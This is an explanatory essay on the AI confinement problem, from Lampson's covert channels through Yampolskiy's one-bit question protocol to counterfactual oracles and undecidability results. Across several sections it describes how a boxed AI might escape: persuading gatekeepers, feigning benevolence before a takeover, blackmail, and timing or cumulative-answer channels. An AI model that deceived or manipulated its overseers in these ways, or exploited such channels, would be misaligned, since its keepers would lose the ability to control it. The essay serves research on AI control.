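# The AI confinement problem: Roman Yampolskiy's "Leakproofing the Singularity" and the attempt to box a superintelligence

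## From leaking programs to a sealed virtual world, 1973 to 2010

The AI confinement problem is the task of running an artificial intelligence so that it can exchange information with the outside world only through routes its operators have authorised. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy named the problem in 2012 in his paper "Leakproofing the Singularity". The worry is that people might build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, before they know whether it is safe. An obvious precaution is to keep it on an isolated computer with restricted inputs and outputs, informally called an AI box. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether any box could hold a superintelligence.

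Yampolskiy's paper joined two lines of thought that had developed separately in computer security and philosophy. Butler Lampson, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), asked how to run somebody else's program without letting it leak the data it works on. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that such a world could never be perfectly sealed.

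### The customer, the service and the owner

Lampson described a customer who gives data to a program, the service, which belongs to someone else, its owner. A service that calculates income tax, for example, needs the customer's salary figures, but its owner should not see them. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it. Stopping it from passing on data it had rightly received was harder. Leaks were also harder to detect than errors, because a customer can use wrong tax calculations to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

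Confinement here means running the service so that it can pass information out only through authorised routes. Lampson wanted a method that would work on any program, including one written to leak. He did not require every program to keep working under confinement, and one that tried to escape might get stuck. He listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into storage, legitimate and covert channels.

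A storage channel is anything the operating system maintains that the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious channel relies on the fact that many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can hold a file open for reading or leave it closed, and the owner's program can try to open the same file for writing. A refusal means 1 and a success means 0. With two more files acting as clocks, so that each side can tell when the other is ready, the service can send a stream of bits without writing to any file.

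The bill is an example of a legitimate channel, an output that the program is meant to have. The owner must get a copy, so nobody can block it. But a service that sets the amount can use it to encode information about the customer. A bill with N possible values carries up to log₂ N bits, so a bill in whole dollars from $0 to $1,023 can carry ten bits, enough to give the customer's salary to the nearest thousand dollars. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating the leak is harder, because even a choice between two prices can carry one bit, which is enough to reveal whether the customer earns more than a certain sum.

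Covert channels are routes that nobody designed to carry information at all. A service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and a second program on the same machine can pick up the pattern from changes in the machine's performance. The signal is noisy and perhaps very slow. Information theory supplies codes that get messages through noise, however, so the channel works no matter how faint the effect is, provided it is not zero. (Security researchers later stretched the term to cover storage channels too, as Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, points out.)

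Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, so that it cannot save the customer's figures and hand them over when the owner next calls it. Most systems of the time made this easy to enforce. A memoryless program would be confined if it were also totally isolated, meaning that it made no calls on any other program. Lampson called this second rule "quite impractical". "Any other program" includes the supervisor, the core of the operating system. The file-lock trick uses an innocent-looking request to the supervisor, and the trick with the machine's load needs no explicit request, because input, output and the sharing of processor time involve the supervisor anyway.

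Transitivity is more relaxed, letting a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. The people who write the supervisor must list every channel through which it could leak and then block each one.

Masking, which deals with the legitimate and covert channels, requires the customer to determine everything the service puts into them. Industrial purchasing already handled bills this way, though Lampson granted that the idea sounds absurd. The vendor publishes specifications, the customer computes the price from them, and the vendor may turn the job down. Because the customer computes the amount, the service cannot use it to send information to the owner. For covert channels Lampson added enforcement, in which the supervisor makes the program's effect on the machine match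 what the customer specified, by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. The principle is simple, but the waste may be large. A customer who will tolerate some leakage can instead just bound the capacity of the covert channels, the rate at which they can carry bits.

How well a limit on the leakage rate protects a secret depends on the secret's size. Millen recalls that official American guidance once treated 100 bits per second as a high rate, and observes that a 512-bit encryption key may be the most valuable thing on the machine. A channel carrying one bit per second could leak that key in under nine minutes.

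The scheme also needs a complete list of channels, but Lampson acknowledged that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He said his examples were all he had been able to think of, and called the result a plausibility argument. Millen met this difficulty early in his career, at the research organisation MITRE. He had just proved mathematically that an experimental secure operating-system kernel satisfied its formal security model. The kernel's designer then explained how a highly classified process could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but the model did not cover this channel.

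In 1975, Steven Lipner judged that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels imposed a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook's *Confinement*, 2007). He thought closing covert channels might be impossible where programs share physical hardware, according to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*.

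### Boxes, games and oracles

In Lampson's problem, a leak harms the customer because the program's owner is outside to receive it. People who proposed to box an AI feared instead what the machine's output might lead its own keepers to do. That danger exists even if the machine has no accomplice outside.

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early proposal of this kind in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, suggesting that people could confine machines of superhuman intelligence and study and use their outputs safely. The book also outlined a sealed laboratory for nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains the appeal of that idea by scale, since a wall one centimetre thick is to a device a thousandth of a millimetre across as a wall kilometres thick is to a person. Thick walls are a better defence against tiny machines than against a machine whose keepers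 want to read its answers. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made roughly this objection in 1993. If you were locked in your house, he wrote, with only a narrow line of communication to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

Supporters of boxing replied that a person can always refuse to act on advice. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to test that reply by role-play. He played the AI, and the other player was the gatekeeper, who can talk to the boxed AI and has the power to release it. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum, $10 in the first game (March 2002, against Nathan Russell) and $20 in the second (July 2002, against David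 McFadzean). Both gatekeepers let him out. In an email that July, Yudkowsky said the second game lasted about four hours. He later played three more games, against people who had offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. He won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped playing.

The rules he wrote down after the second game helped the AI player in some ways and limited him in others. The gatekeeper had to keep engaging with the AI until the minimum time was up. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could say he had supplied one and dictate the result of any test of it. But the AI player could not offer the gatekeeper real money or favours. The gatekeeper also had to release the AI voluntarily, so being tricked into typing the words of release did not count.

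The games are evidence against the claim that nothing anyone could type would move a person who had firmly resolved to say no. Some people who believed this about themselves were wrong, even though their opponent was only human. It is hard to conclude much more from the games. Both players had to keep the conversation secret, so nobody can check what worked, or whether it would work on anyone else. Yudkowsky explained on the same mailing list that he did not want readers to look over a transcript and decide that they would have held firm. Hal Finney, another member of the list, wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. The later results give his doubt some support. Yudkowsky's two defeats both came in games with serious money at stake, and the gatekeeper who lost the third game recalled having set out to be indifferent to the stakes.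 A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than a bet, but a real superintelligence would also have far more to offer and longer than an afternoon to persuade them. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They are better evidence against complacency than for the view that a superintelligence would always win.

Another way to confine an AI is to restrict its purpose. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an oracle AI, which would act on the world only by answering questions, and LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits him with the name. The idea was already circulating by December 2005, when Bostrom argued in a mailing-list message that whoever could question such a machine would be very powerful, so the right to ask would need limits, but that a wise asker could use the answers to make later steps in AI development safer. Yudkowsky was unconvinced.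 In *Dreams of Friendliness* he wrote that he returned to the concept every year or so and asked himself how much safety it would add. He thought it should be called "Friendly Oracle AI", since its builders would still have to do all the theoretical work of giving it acceptable goals. Even a computer that only answers questions has a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, because it still acts physically on its surroundings. Yudkowsky's example was a spinning hard drive, which moves nearby objects by minute amounts.

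### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers discussed boxing in his work on the singularity, by which he meant an explosion of intelligence in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. He used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. One way to make the process safer is to give the systems good values. But even designers who believed they had done so would want to check before releasing them, and they would need some kind of barrier while they checked.

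An AI checked in a robot body would compete with humans for space and energy, and could hurt them. So Chalmers suggested creating AI and AI+ in virtual worlds, simulated environments inside a computer, where a system can do as it likes without acting directly on our world. Researchers could watch it in many different environments. Ideally, the laws of the simulation would allow no action inside it to open a way out, unlike in the film *The Matrix*, where swallowing a red pill opens one. AI+ systems might build better successors inside the simulation, up to AI++, while humans watched and decided at leisure whether to give any of them access to the outside world. Chalmers called this the leakproof singularity.

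He then argued that a completely sealed virtual world is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be of any use or interest to us, an AI must have some effect on us, and we must at least be able to observe it. But as soon as we observe the virtual world, information has leaked out of it. Someone could perhaps seal a simulation completely by never looking at it, but it would then be of no use or interest to us.

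So far this shows only that information gets out, not that the AI does. Chalmers added that the people in charge will presumably have some way to give the system more access, by connecting it to the internet or to machinery, and that many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on their using it. The system therefore only has to make someone want to grant that access, which it can do without breaking the simulation's laws. An AI+ that can talk to us might describe the diseases it could cure and the people who will die in the coming months without its help. An AI++ could understand human psychology well enough to determine which messages will get it released. The only experiments Chalmers offered for this step were Yudkowsky's games, which he cited in a footnote. Otherwise, the step rests on the assumption that a large enough advantage in intelligence brings the power to persuade almost anyone,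 which is plausible but which he did not argue for at any length.

Even without conversation, an AI++ with access to human texts could use them to model our psychology, then behave in whatever way would lead an observer to let it out. Designers must therefore stop information from leaking in as well as systems from leaking out, which rules out both direct communication and data about us. (This would exclude the leading AI systems of 2026, which learn from vast amounts of human writing.) Some information gets in regardless, because humans designed the virtual world and an intelligent inhabitant can draw inferences from the design. Designers should minimize the world's quirks and any hints that it was designed. Even then, an AI++ might notice hints they had missed, or act on the mere possibility that someone was watching. Chalmers concluded of a superintelligence in a virtual world that "if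 it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels is hard to apply to an AI+. A customer can mask the bill because they can compute the right amount beforehand, but observers would have little reason to build an AI+ if they could already compute what it would do.

Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds. He was pessimistic about AI++ but thought the prospects better for the early stages of AI and AI+. He argued that if designers avoid red pills and communication, they can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which they can watch these systems without handing over control, and that this is almost certainly safer than starting with robots. The seven maxims that sum up his advice include "No red pills" and "Minimize input".

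Chalmers acknowledged that a simulated world can run no faster than the computer underneath it, and that simulating something like a whole physical world would take enormous processing power. Designers could avoid most of that by giving the world a simple physics and running the AI's mind as a separate process, as video games do with their characters. The inhabitants would then find no brains when they examined their own bodies, and he expected them to conclude that mind and body are separate substances. They would also find it hard to improve themselves, because they would have no access to the processes that produce their thoughts. He did not consider this much of a loss, since it gives humans time to study early systems without an intelligence explosion inside the box.

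If the systems look helpful to the observers, their makers can remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the systems a connection to the physical world and access to their own code. The final safeguard is then the observers' judgment, which Chalmers expected an AI++ to exploit, so the method depends on humans being able to stop while the systems are still fairly weak. If the systems look bad, their makers can leave them in isolation. Chalmers doubted that the makers could simply switch the simulation off, because this would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. He suggested slowing the simulation's clock instead and working on different systems in other virtual worlds in the meantime.

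## The 2012 paper: its definition, its question protocol and the first objections

Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, wrote *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) for a symposium on Chalmers's article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers counted about twelve of the 26 contributions that mainly argued over whether a singularity, or AI at all, would ever arrive, and only three, including Yampolskiy's, that dealt mainly with how people should handle one. The paper defines the confinement problem, reviews existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposes a protocol for getting answers out of a confined superintelligence.

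### The program as the adversary

Yampolskiy defines the confinement problem as preventing an AI from exchanging any information without authorisation, through any channel. The AI escapes if it violates the confinement protocol, the rules that set what information it may exchange.

In Lampson's version of the problem, a customer had a secret that the program's owner might want. In Yampolskiy's, the program itself is the adversary, and everyone outside needs protection from it. His definition covers information going in as well as out, which includes Chalmers's advice to keep data about humans away from the AI. Leaks are also harder to assess in Yampolskiy's version. A customer can compare the length in bits of a salary or an encryption key with the capacity of a channel, but nobody can say how many bits a superintelligence would need to do damage, because that depends on what people do after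 reading them.

Escape in this sense includes more than a program copying itself onto the internet. If the protocol forbids release, an AI that persuades a guard to release it has escaped, as has one that gets out through a flaw in the operating system. But an AI can do harm without escaping. It breaks no rule if it gives a permitted answer to a permitted question, even if it knows that people will hurt themselves by acting on the answer. Safety therefore depends heavily on which questions and answers the protocol permits.

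Yampolskiy compared dangerous AI to malicious software, in a passage he later quoted in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). Viruses, spyware and worms can already sabotage the programs that run financial markets, power stations and traffic lights. He called such malware hazardous software, and feared that "hazardous intelligent software" would pose risks that nobody had yet seen from malware of subhuman intelligence. He also proposed a hazard symbol for AI in his book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015).

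The comparison with a computer virus lets Yampolskiy set aside the question of what an AI would want, because researchers who study a virus simply assume that it will spread if it can. But they don't need to use anything the virus produces, whereas people would keep a superintelligence in order to use its output. The comparison also assumes that the people holding the hazardous program want to contain it. By 2015 Yampolskiy had come to think that the most important problem in AI safety was AI deliberately made malevolent, and a box offers no protection if the builder wants to let the AI out.

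The confinement chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* sorts the possible escape routes into social engineering (manipulating people instead of machines), attacks through the system's own resources, attacks that rely on physics beyond current knowledge, pseudoscientific attacks, external causes, and information leaking in. Among the external causes, Yampolskiy included outsiders who want to free the AI, such as hackers and campaigners for machine rights, some of whom might sincerely believe that all intelligent beings should be free. The list is incomplete even with its more speculative categories. Lampson had found no rigorous way to list every channel in an ordinary computer system, and listing what a superintelligence might think of is harder still.

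### Taking the guard out of the conversation

In the companion paper *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) reported a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain such confinement. He also observed that Bostrom's oracle AI could range from a system that answers any question to one that answers only Yes, No or Unknown on a single topic. These versions differ enormously in how much information they let out. A page of 2,000 characters, at the usual eight bits each, takes up 16,000 bits, while a choice among Yes, No and Unknown carries log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6.

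Yampolskiy wanted to stay near the bottom of this scale. He argued that open-ended questions make social engineering possible, because an AI that is free to compose its answer can use it to manipulate the reader.

Yampolskiy wanted all supervision, maintenance and interaction to go through "unintelligent programs, which have no option to release the AI", rather than have people guard it in person. Nobody can flatter, frighten or bribe a program that only copies a Yes or a No from one machine to another, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers could follow an argument and had the power to act on it.

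In the confinement paper, Yampolskiy called those games "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". Yet in the companion paper he credited Yudkowsky with doing more than any other researcher to discredit the AI box, and with demonstrating that human-level intelligence is enough to escape one. Both judgments can be right, since the rules may have been slanted and people still sometimes gave in. But the games have little bearing on a box without a gatekeeper.

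A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Yampolskiy wrote as if nobody could game an unintelligent program. A program that cannot understand an argument may still have bugs, and a more capable attacker will find more of them. Slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledge that future AIs may discover new security vulnerabilities, but add that vulnerabilities "aren't magic" and that engineers can identify their types and limit the risk in advance. This helps Yampolskiy's case somewhat, because a program that passes on a single bit can be very short. People have a fair chance of checking every line of it, and they have no comparable way to check a guard. The hardware and operating system underneath are much harder to check, though, and people still have to write the questions and act on the answers.

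Yampolskiy proposed obfuscating the AI's source code and hardware configuration to make it harder for the AI to study itself. He would also supply its important modules only under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The AI could then run those modules, and even use them to improve itself, but could not analyse them. Another LessWrong reader asked why he would not encrypt the whole system, since the other measures would add little to an encryption scheme that worked and had been proved correct. Full encryption would do more to hide the AI's workings and surroundings from it, but it would not protect people from a bad answer, because they have to decrypt an answer before they can use it.

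### Two cures and one bit

Yampolskiy defines a safe question as one that a human could answer without the superintelligence's help, and the AI must pick its reply from a restricted set. In his example, a scientist is considering two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test, and the scientist thinks them equally likely to succeed. The scientist could toss a coin or ask the AI which to try first.

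The scientist words the question so that it has only two possible answers, and a group of experts can check that it is safe. An unintelligent program passes the question to the AI and returns one bit, 0 for the first cure or 1 for the second. The scientist then spends three years on that cure and turns to the other if it fails.

Yampolskiy thought this safe because the scientist already considers both answers equally likely, so the AI's answer can't lead anywhere that a coin toss couldn't. The AI can only speed up work that humans could do anyway, like a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test. A single bit also leaves hardly any room for a hidden message. But a scientist who considers both answers equally likely has no reason to suspect a false one.

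His reasoning assumes that a wrong first choice only delays the cure. If exactly one of the two works, a scientist who guesses has an even chance of losing three years, for an expected delay of 1.5 years. A truthful AI that knows the answer would eliminate that delay, while a hostile one would raise it to three years. Asking is therefore better than guessing only if the AI is more likely than not to point to the right cure, and nothing in the protocol makes that likely. The protocol does limit the damage from any one lie, but a three-year delay to a cancer cure would still mean a great many deaths.

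Asking the AI is more useful when the list of candidates is longer. If only one of eight candidates works, a scientist who guesses and tests them one at a time will go through 3.5 failures on average and lose 10.5 years. A truthful AI saves all of that time. A hostile AI can name a candidate that fails, which wastes three years and leaves the scientist guessing among the other seven. The expected delay is then 12 years, still only 1.5 more than with guessing alone. In general, with N candidates, a truthful answer saves 3(N − 1)/2 years and a lie adds 1.5, so asking reduces the expected delay if the AI is right more often than one time in N. However, a longer list also gives the AI a wider channel, since a choice among eight carries three bits.

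These sums assume that the wrong cures fail. If each of two cures instead has an independent 50% chance of working, both will work one time in four. The scientist will stop at the first success, so in those cases the AI's answer decides which cure humanity gets. The AI may know that one of them has a side effect that will take decades to appear, and it could pick that cure every time, while a coin toss would pick it only half the time. Yampolskiy's claim that the answer in no way changes the outcome does not hold in this version, even though the question looks the same and the answer is still one bit.

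### What "verifiably secure" covers

Yampolskiy believed that his communication protocol was "verifiably secure against information leaking" even if the AI had a full description of it, provided that people implemented it correctly. Cryptographers similarly expect a cipher to remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The claim is reasonable for the answer itself, since an inspector can see that the line carries only a 0 or a 1. But an AI that chooses when to answer can send more. If an observer can tell 1,024 different delays apart, the timing carries ten extra bits. A refusal to answer also serves as a third possible reply. The unintelligent program could close both gaps by releasing every answer at a fixed time and replacing silence with a random bit. But it can only close gaps that its designers have thought of, which was already the weak point of Lampson's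 scheme.

One-bit answers also add up, since twenty of them can come in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Twenty bits are too few to hide even three characters of ordinary computer text. The answers matter more as a way of steering people. If people act on every answer, the AI has selected one course of action out of more than a million. Humans proposed each step and the AI cannot add an option of its own, which is a real restriction. But experts who review the questions separately look at only 40 possible answers. Reviewing every combination for one minute each would take them about two years without a break.

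Erasing the AI's memory after each answer would make it harder for the AI to spread a plan over many questions. Lampson similarly required his confined programs to be memoryless, and Yampolskiy's companion paper mentions a proposal to make such erasure a legal requirement. But a capable system might still infer its earlier answers from a new question. For example, someone who asks how to manufacture the second cure has presumably already tested it.

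People can therefore verify how much information comes out, but they cannot verify in the same way that an answer is true or that acting on it will turn out well. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Yampolskiy said more generally that "just because it's only information doesn't mean it's safe," since information is easy to convert into actions in the world.

### A little more time

The LessWrong reader who distrusted unintelligent programs also doubted that anyone could construct a safe question for a non-trivial case. The cancer example partly answers this doubt, because the choice between two three-year projects is not trivial. But Yampolskiy's definition sets no limit on how long humans may take to find the answer without the AI, and the more time a question saves, the less plausible it is that the question meets the definition. With 1,024 candidate cures, humans could in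 principle test them one by one, wasting about 1,500 years on average before reaching the right one. A truthful AI could save all that time with a ten-bit answer. The question would be very valuable, but it is a stretch to say that humans could have answered it on their own.

The same reader asked how the protocol could stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to relax the constraints bit by bit. This seems the more serious objection, because the AI would only need to give correct answers, not smuggle out a message. After a run of correct answers, a scientist will want to know why the second cure works, which is an open-ended question. The expert reviewers can refuse to pass it on, and the program in the middle has no option to release anything, but people appointed the reviewers and wrote the program, and they can replace both. Yampolskiy's rules are a good defence against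 an AI that wins over one guard in one conversation, but they help much less if a laboratory gradually changes its mind over ten years.

Yampolskiy thought long-term, secure confinement was unlikely to be possible, but he hoped the protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent and satisfactory solution. In the meantime, humanity would have something close to a superintelligent oracle. He nevertheless held that nobody should ever let the AI out.

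Chalmers replied to the symposium later in 2012. He called Yampolskiy's article excellent and found the link to Lampson especially interesting, but he was not sure he agreed with Yampolskiy about release if there was reason to believe the AI would be benign. He argued that as technology progresses, somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign.

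Much here depends on how the keepers could come to believe their AI was benign. They would learn very little about its character from one-bit answers alone. Yampolskiy later warned, following Bostrom, that an AI might pretend to be benign for years and pass every relevant test while it waited to take over. But Chalmers's argument requires only that the keepers have good reason to think their AI is safer than the one a less careful group will eventually release. This argument is strong only if a rival is close behind, since otherwise the keepers could wait and learn more.

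The same competition limits how much time the protocol can provide. Another contributor, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had proposed building an "AI Nanny" to watch for and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist by the time the Nanny was ready. An AI that may only answer safe questions would be at a similar disadvantage against rivals that can act freely. The protocol would therefore provide extra time only until someone else built a comparable system without a box.

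## Later arguments about whether a superintelligence can be confined

### Boxing as one method among several

Bostrom returned to the oracle AI with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke drew on that analysis to list ways an oracle could escape a box with no technical flaws. It could manipulate its keepers, pretend to be benevolent, or use blackmail or bribery. It could also give answers whose effects on the world would eventually lead to its release. This might work even if its keepers refuse to discuss release, because the oracle would never have to ask them.

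Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classed boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do, rather than motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control also includes incentives, stunting and tripwires. Incentives make the AI depend on rewards that humans control. Stunting gives it inferior hardware or data, and a tripwire shuts it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, sets out this scheme in a table.

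Bostrom found weaknesses in all of this. For example, an AI may not trust humans to deliver a promised reward. Complete isolation would give up the benefits of a superintelligence, and he argued that restricting it to minimal communication would not fully guarantee safety. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy cited Bostrom's book in reporting general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. A box can hold an AI while its makers work on its goals, but if they let it out or the box fails, safety depends on those goals alone.

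### Oracles with no reason to escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to design a boxed oracle that would gain nothing by manipulating its keepers. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks only to maximize its reward. At least one of its possible outputs would get it released, which would bring the largest reward. An ordinary oracle in this position would choose that output.

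If operators switched an oracle off before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate the reader, but also no reason to be helpful. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by adding a small probability of an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system records it instead, later compares it with the actual outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down without a reward before people read the answer.

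The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the true value of the quantity, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score for accuracy. A suitable score is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. Suppose a share will be worth either $80 or $120, with equal probability, and the oracle loses points equal to the square of its error. It always loses 400 points if it predicts $100, but if it predicts $120 it loses either nothing or 1,600 points, an average of 800. Because the oracle can earn a reward only in an erasure, it does best to answer as though nobody will read its answer.

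This matters because a prediction can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on predictions that people did not see. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would predict 10.5 for the same company, and the profit would then be exactly 10.5, which is 75% higher than it would have been without the prediction. The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy but has no incentive to steer events. The experiment did not test whether the design prevents escape, since a network with 128 hidden neurons had no means of escaping.

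Operators can only ask a counterfactual oracle questions they can answer without it. If they ask whether a treatment works, they must actually test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They must also not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because an oracle that accounted for this would be predicting a world in which people still read an oracle's answer. The automated system that gives the reward must also be impossible to manipulate.

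In exchange, Armstrong and O'Rourke allow answers of any length, because they think they have removed the AI's motive to manipulate people. Yampolskiy wanted short answers because he assumed that the AI would use any freedom to manipulate people. If Armstrong and O'Rourke are wrong, a long answer gives the AI plenty of room to do so.

Their low-bandwidth oracle is closer to Yampolskiy's safe questions. It chooses from a list of answers that its operators believe cannot lead to its release, and in the extreme case it can say only yes or no. But it also receives a reward for good answers, which the 2012 protocol did not provide. For example, if the oracle is asked which research project to fund, the operators can fund its choice and another project picked at random, then reward it according to how much better its choice does. A laboratory could treat candidate cures the same way, giving the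 AI a reason to name the right one.

The reward must cover only the next answer. An oracle that optimized for later rewards might give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they cannot check half an answer on its own, neither oracle will have received its reward when people read the combined message, and both would gain from making it one that gets them released. The operators should therefore split a question into parts that they can check one by one before going on.

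Unlike the counterfactual oracle's answers, the low-bandwidth oracle's answers are always read, so they can still be self-fulfilling. If it names a share as next week's best performer, investors may bid up the price and prove it right. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

Both designs do more than Yampolskiy's protocol to make truthful answers likely. But they depend on a superintelligence caring about exactly the reward its builders specified, and caring about it only until the episode ends. Giving an AI such goals is motivation selection, and builders who could do it that precisely would have much less need for a box.

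### What the undecidability proof rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues approached the subject through computability theory, the study of what computer programs can work out. They defined containing a superintelligence as stopping it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and letting it act otherwise. They considered a program R that receives the state of the world as its input, D. They wanted a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm humans. A second procedure would then run R only if the result was "false".

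Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

For any program T and input I, a larger program called HaltHarm can run T on I in isolation, where T can affect nobody. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms humans, so it does harm only if T halts on I. A Harm procedure that could determine whether any program will harm humans could therefore be applied to HaltHarm to solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can solve the halting problem, no such Harm procedure exists. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including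 ones like HaltHarm, and conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can judge every program correctly, which leaves open whether people can judge a particular one. For example, a program that only prints 0 and stops is clearly harmless. The paper illustrates the difficulty with the busy beaver, a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as its size allows before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers, but particular cases can be solved. The five-state case was still open in 2021, when the record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer.

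A procedure can also avoid the problem by approving only the programs it can prove harmless and blocking the rest, though it would then block many harmless programs too. Lampson accepted a similar tradeoff in 1973.

More importantly for Yampolskiy's problem, Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfectly contained superintelligence and ask whether experts could verify that it is safe to let out. Their proof also relies on the program T running in isolation without affecting anyone. The theorem therefore counts against a guaranteed test for release, but does not show that engineers cannot confine a particular system by closing its channels. An earlier draft by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, has the same theorem, but its abstract called containment impossible in principle. The published abstract changed this to "total containment".

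The paper anticipates part of this criticism. Engineers do verify restricted kinds of software, for uses such as train scheduling, but Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this cannot help with a superintelligence, which would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to work on epidemics, poverty or climate change. That is a fair objection to verifying an AI with free access to the world. An AI that answers safe questions has no such access, although its keepers still have to judge what will happen if they act on an answer. That would be hard even if the halting problem had a solution, because the world is complicated.

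Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. They point out that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. This doubt is reasonable, but it is based on the superintelligence's abilities rather than on the theorem.

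Yampolskiy himself noted this limit, writing in 2020 that the result had been proved, "but only for arbitrary programs". He agreed with AI safety researchers that, in theory, people can design a particular AI instead of having to judge whatever they are given, but he thought this unlikely in practice. A leading machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, so he put the share of safety-minded researchers at 1%. He calculated that even if they were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which left a 91% chance that people would face an arbitrary one.

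This worry about carelessness is sensible, but "arbitrary" has a different meaning here than in the theorem. A careless laboratory still produces one particular program, which somebody can put on an isolated computer. Its builders may be less likely to isolate it, but no theorem about Turing machines can settle whether they will.

### How much harm one bit can do

A box with well-guarded channels may still let a little information through. Lampson advised limiting the capacity of any channel that nobody can eliminate. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information gets out does not necessarily limit the harm that information does.

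He returns to Lampson's customer, service and owner, but supposes that the service and the owner are strategic, meaning that they can reason about each other and about how to achieve their ends. A strategic service will look for the most damaging fact about the customer, which a program that leaks at random is unlikely to pick out. If the service and the owner share enough knowledge of the world, both may recognise which fact matters most without discussing it, and the service then only has to send its value. One bit can reveal whether somebody has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

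Lampson's limit on capacity still holds here, since one bit is still one bit. What fails is the step from "very little can leak" to "very little harm can result". Schroeder de Witt does not present the gap between leakage and harm as a new discovery, and notes that specialists in information flow already measure leaks by their value to an adversary. His point is that arguments for confinement have usually taken the step for granted. He thinks a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

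- The sender is not strategic.
- The communicating parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

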